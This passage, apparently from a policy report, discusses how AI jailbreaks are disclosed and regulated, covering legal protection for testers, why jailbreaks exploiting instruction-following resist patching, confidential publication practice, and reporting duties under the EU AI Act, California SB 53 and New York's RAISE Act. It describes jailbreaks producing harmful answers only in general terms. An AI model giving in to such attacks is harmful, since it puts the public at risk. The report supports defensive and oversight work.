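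**Legal protection.** Many software companies promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting such research as computer hacking. Jailbreak testers have less protection. Trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and a company's promise not to sue may not cover these testers if it doesn't class jailbreaks as security flaws.

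A written report of a jailbreak proves that the developer knew about a danger, which could help a victim sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this discourages some developers from acknowledging reports. Laws that required developers to record and answer reports would remove this incentive to ignore them.

A programmer can usually find and change the faulty lines behind a software bug, then confirm that the bug is gone. But a jailbreak often exploits a general tendency, such as the model's willingness to follow instructions, which the developer can't remove without making the model useless. Developers usually respond by training a classifier on examples of the attack, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report, but the classifier might miss a different technique with the same effect.

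Google says one reason it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Developers of closed models can also protect every user at once by updating their own servers, whereas a patch for ordinary software protects only the customers who install it.

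Publication is riskier for jailbreaks, though, because a technique may also work on other companies' models or on the developer's next one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest that researchers keep the exact prompts and harmful answers permanently confidential, and publish only a general description once the developer has fixed the problem or had reasonable time to do so.

### What developers must test and report

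The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of new models of this kind have had to test them, including by attacking them as someone trying to misuse them would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

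A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the law. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used it as the main basis for a sample safety framework that companies can adapt (METR, 2025). The earlier version (METR, 2025) included independent assessments of models and set deadlines for reporting incidents according to the severity of the harm. METR warns that the sample may not fully satisfy the law, and doesn't claim that it reduces risks to an acceptable level.

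California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

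A law that holds companies to their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who has authority to stop a release.

Neither the EU's rules nor California's would clearly have required Anthropic to report Amazon's jailbreak. A serious incident under the AI Act involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition also mostly requires injury or catastrophe. A researcher's discovery that a model could help with an attack falls outside both definitions, so regulators may hear of a dangerous jailbreak only after someone has used it.

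The order of 2 June set up a formally voluntary framework for US federal officials to vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days later the government used its export powers against Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a de facto licensing system.

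Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly of significant jailbreaks. Such access can make tests more informative. In earlier work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic supplied versions of a model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop attacks on the weakest version and refine them against stronger ones. The company also wants Congress to replace voluntary promises with rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

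The administration announced its framework for evaluating models in August but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials use anything like the four severity criteria, or whether a narrow jailbreak could get another model withdrawn.
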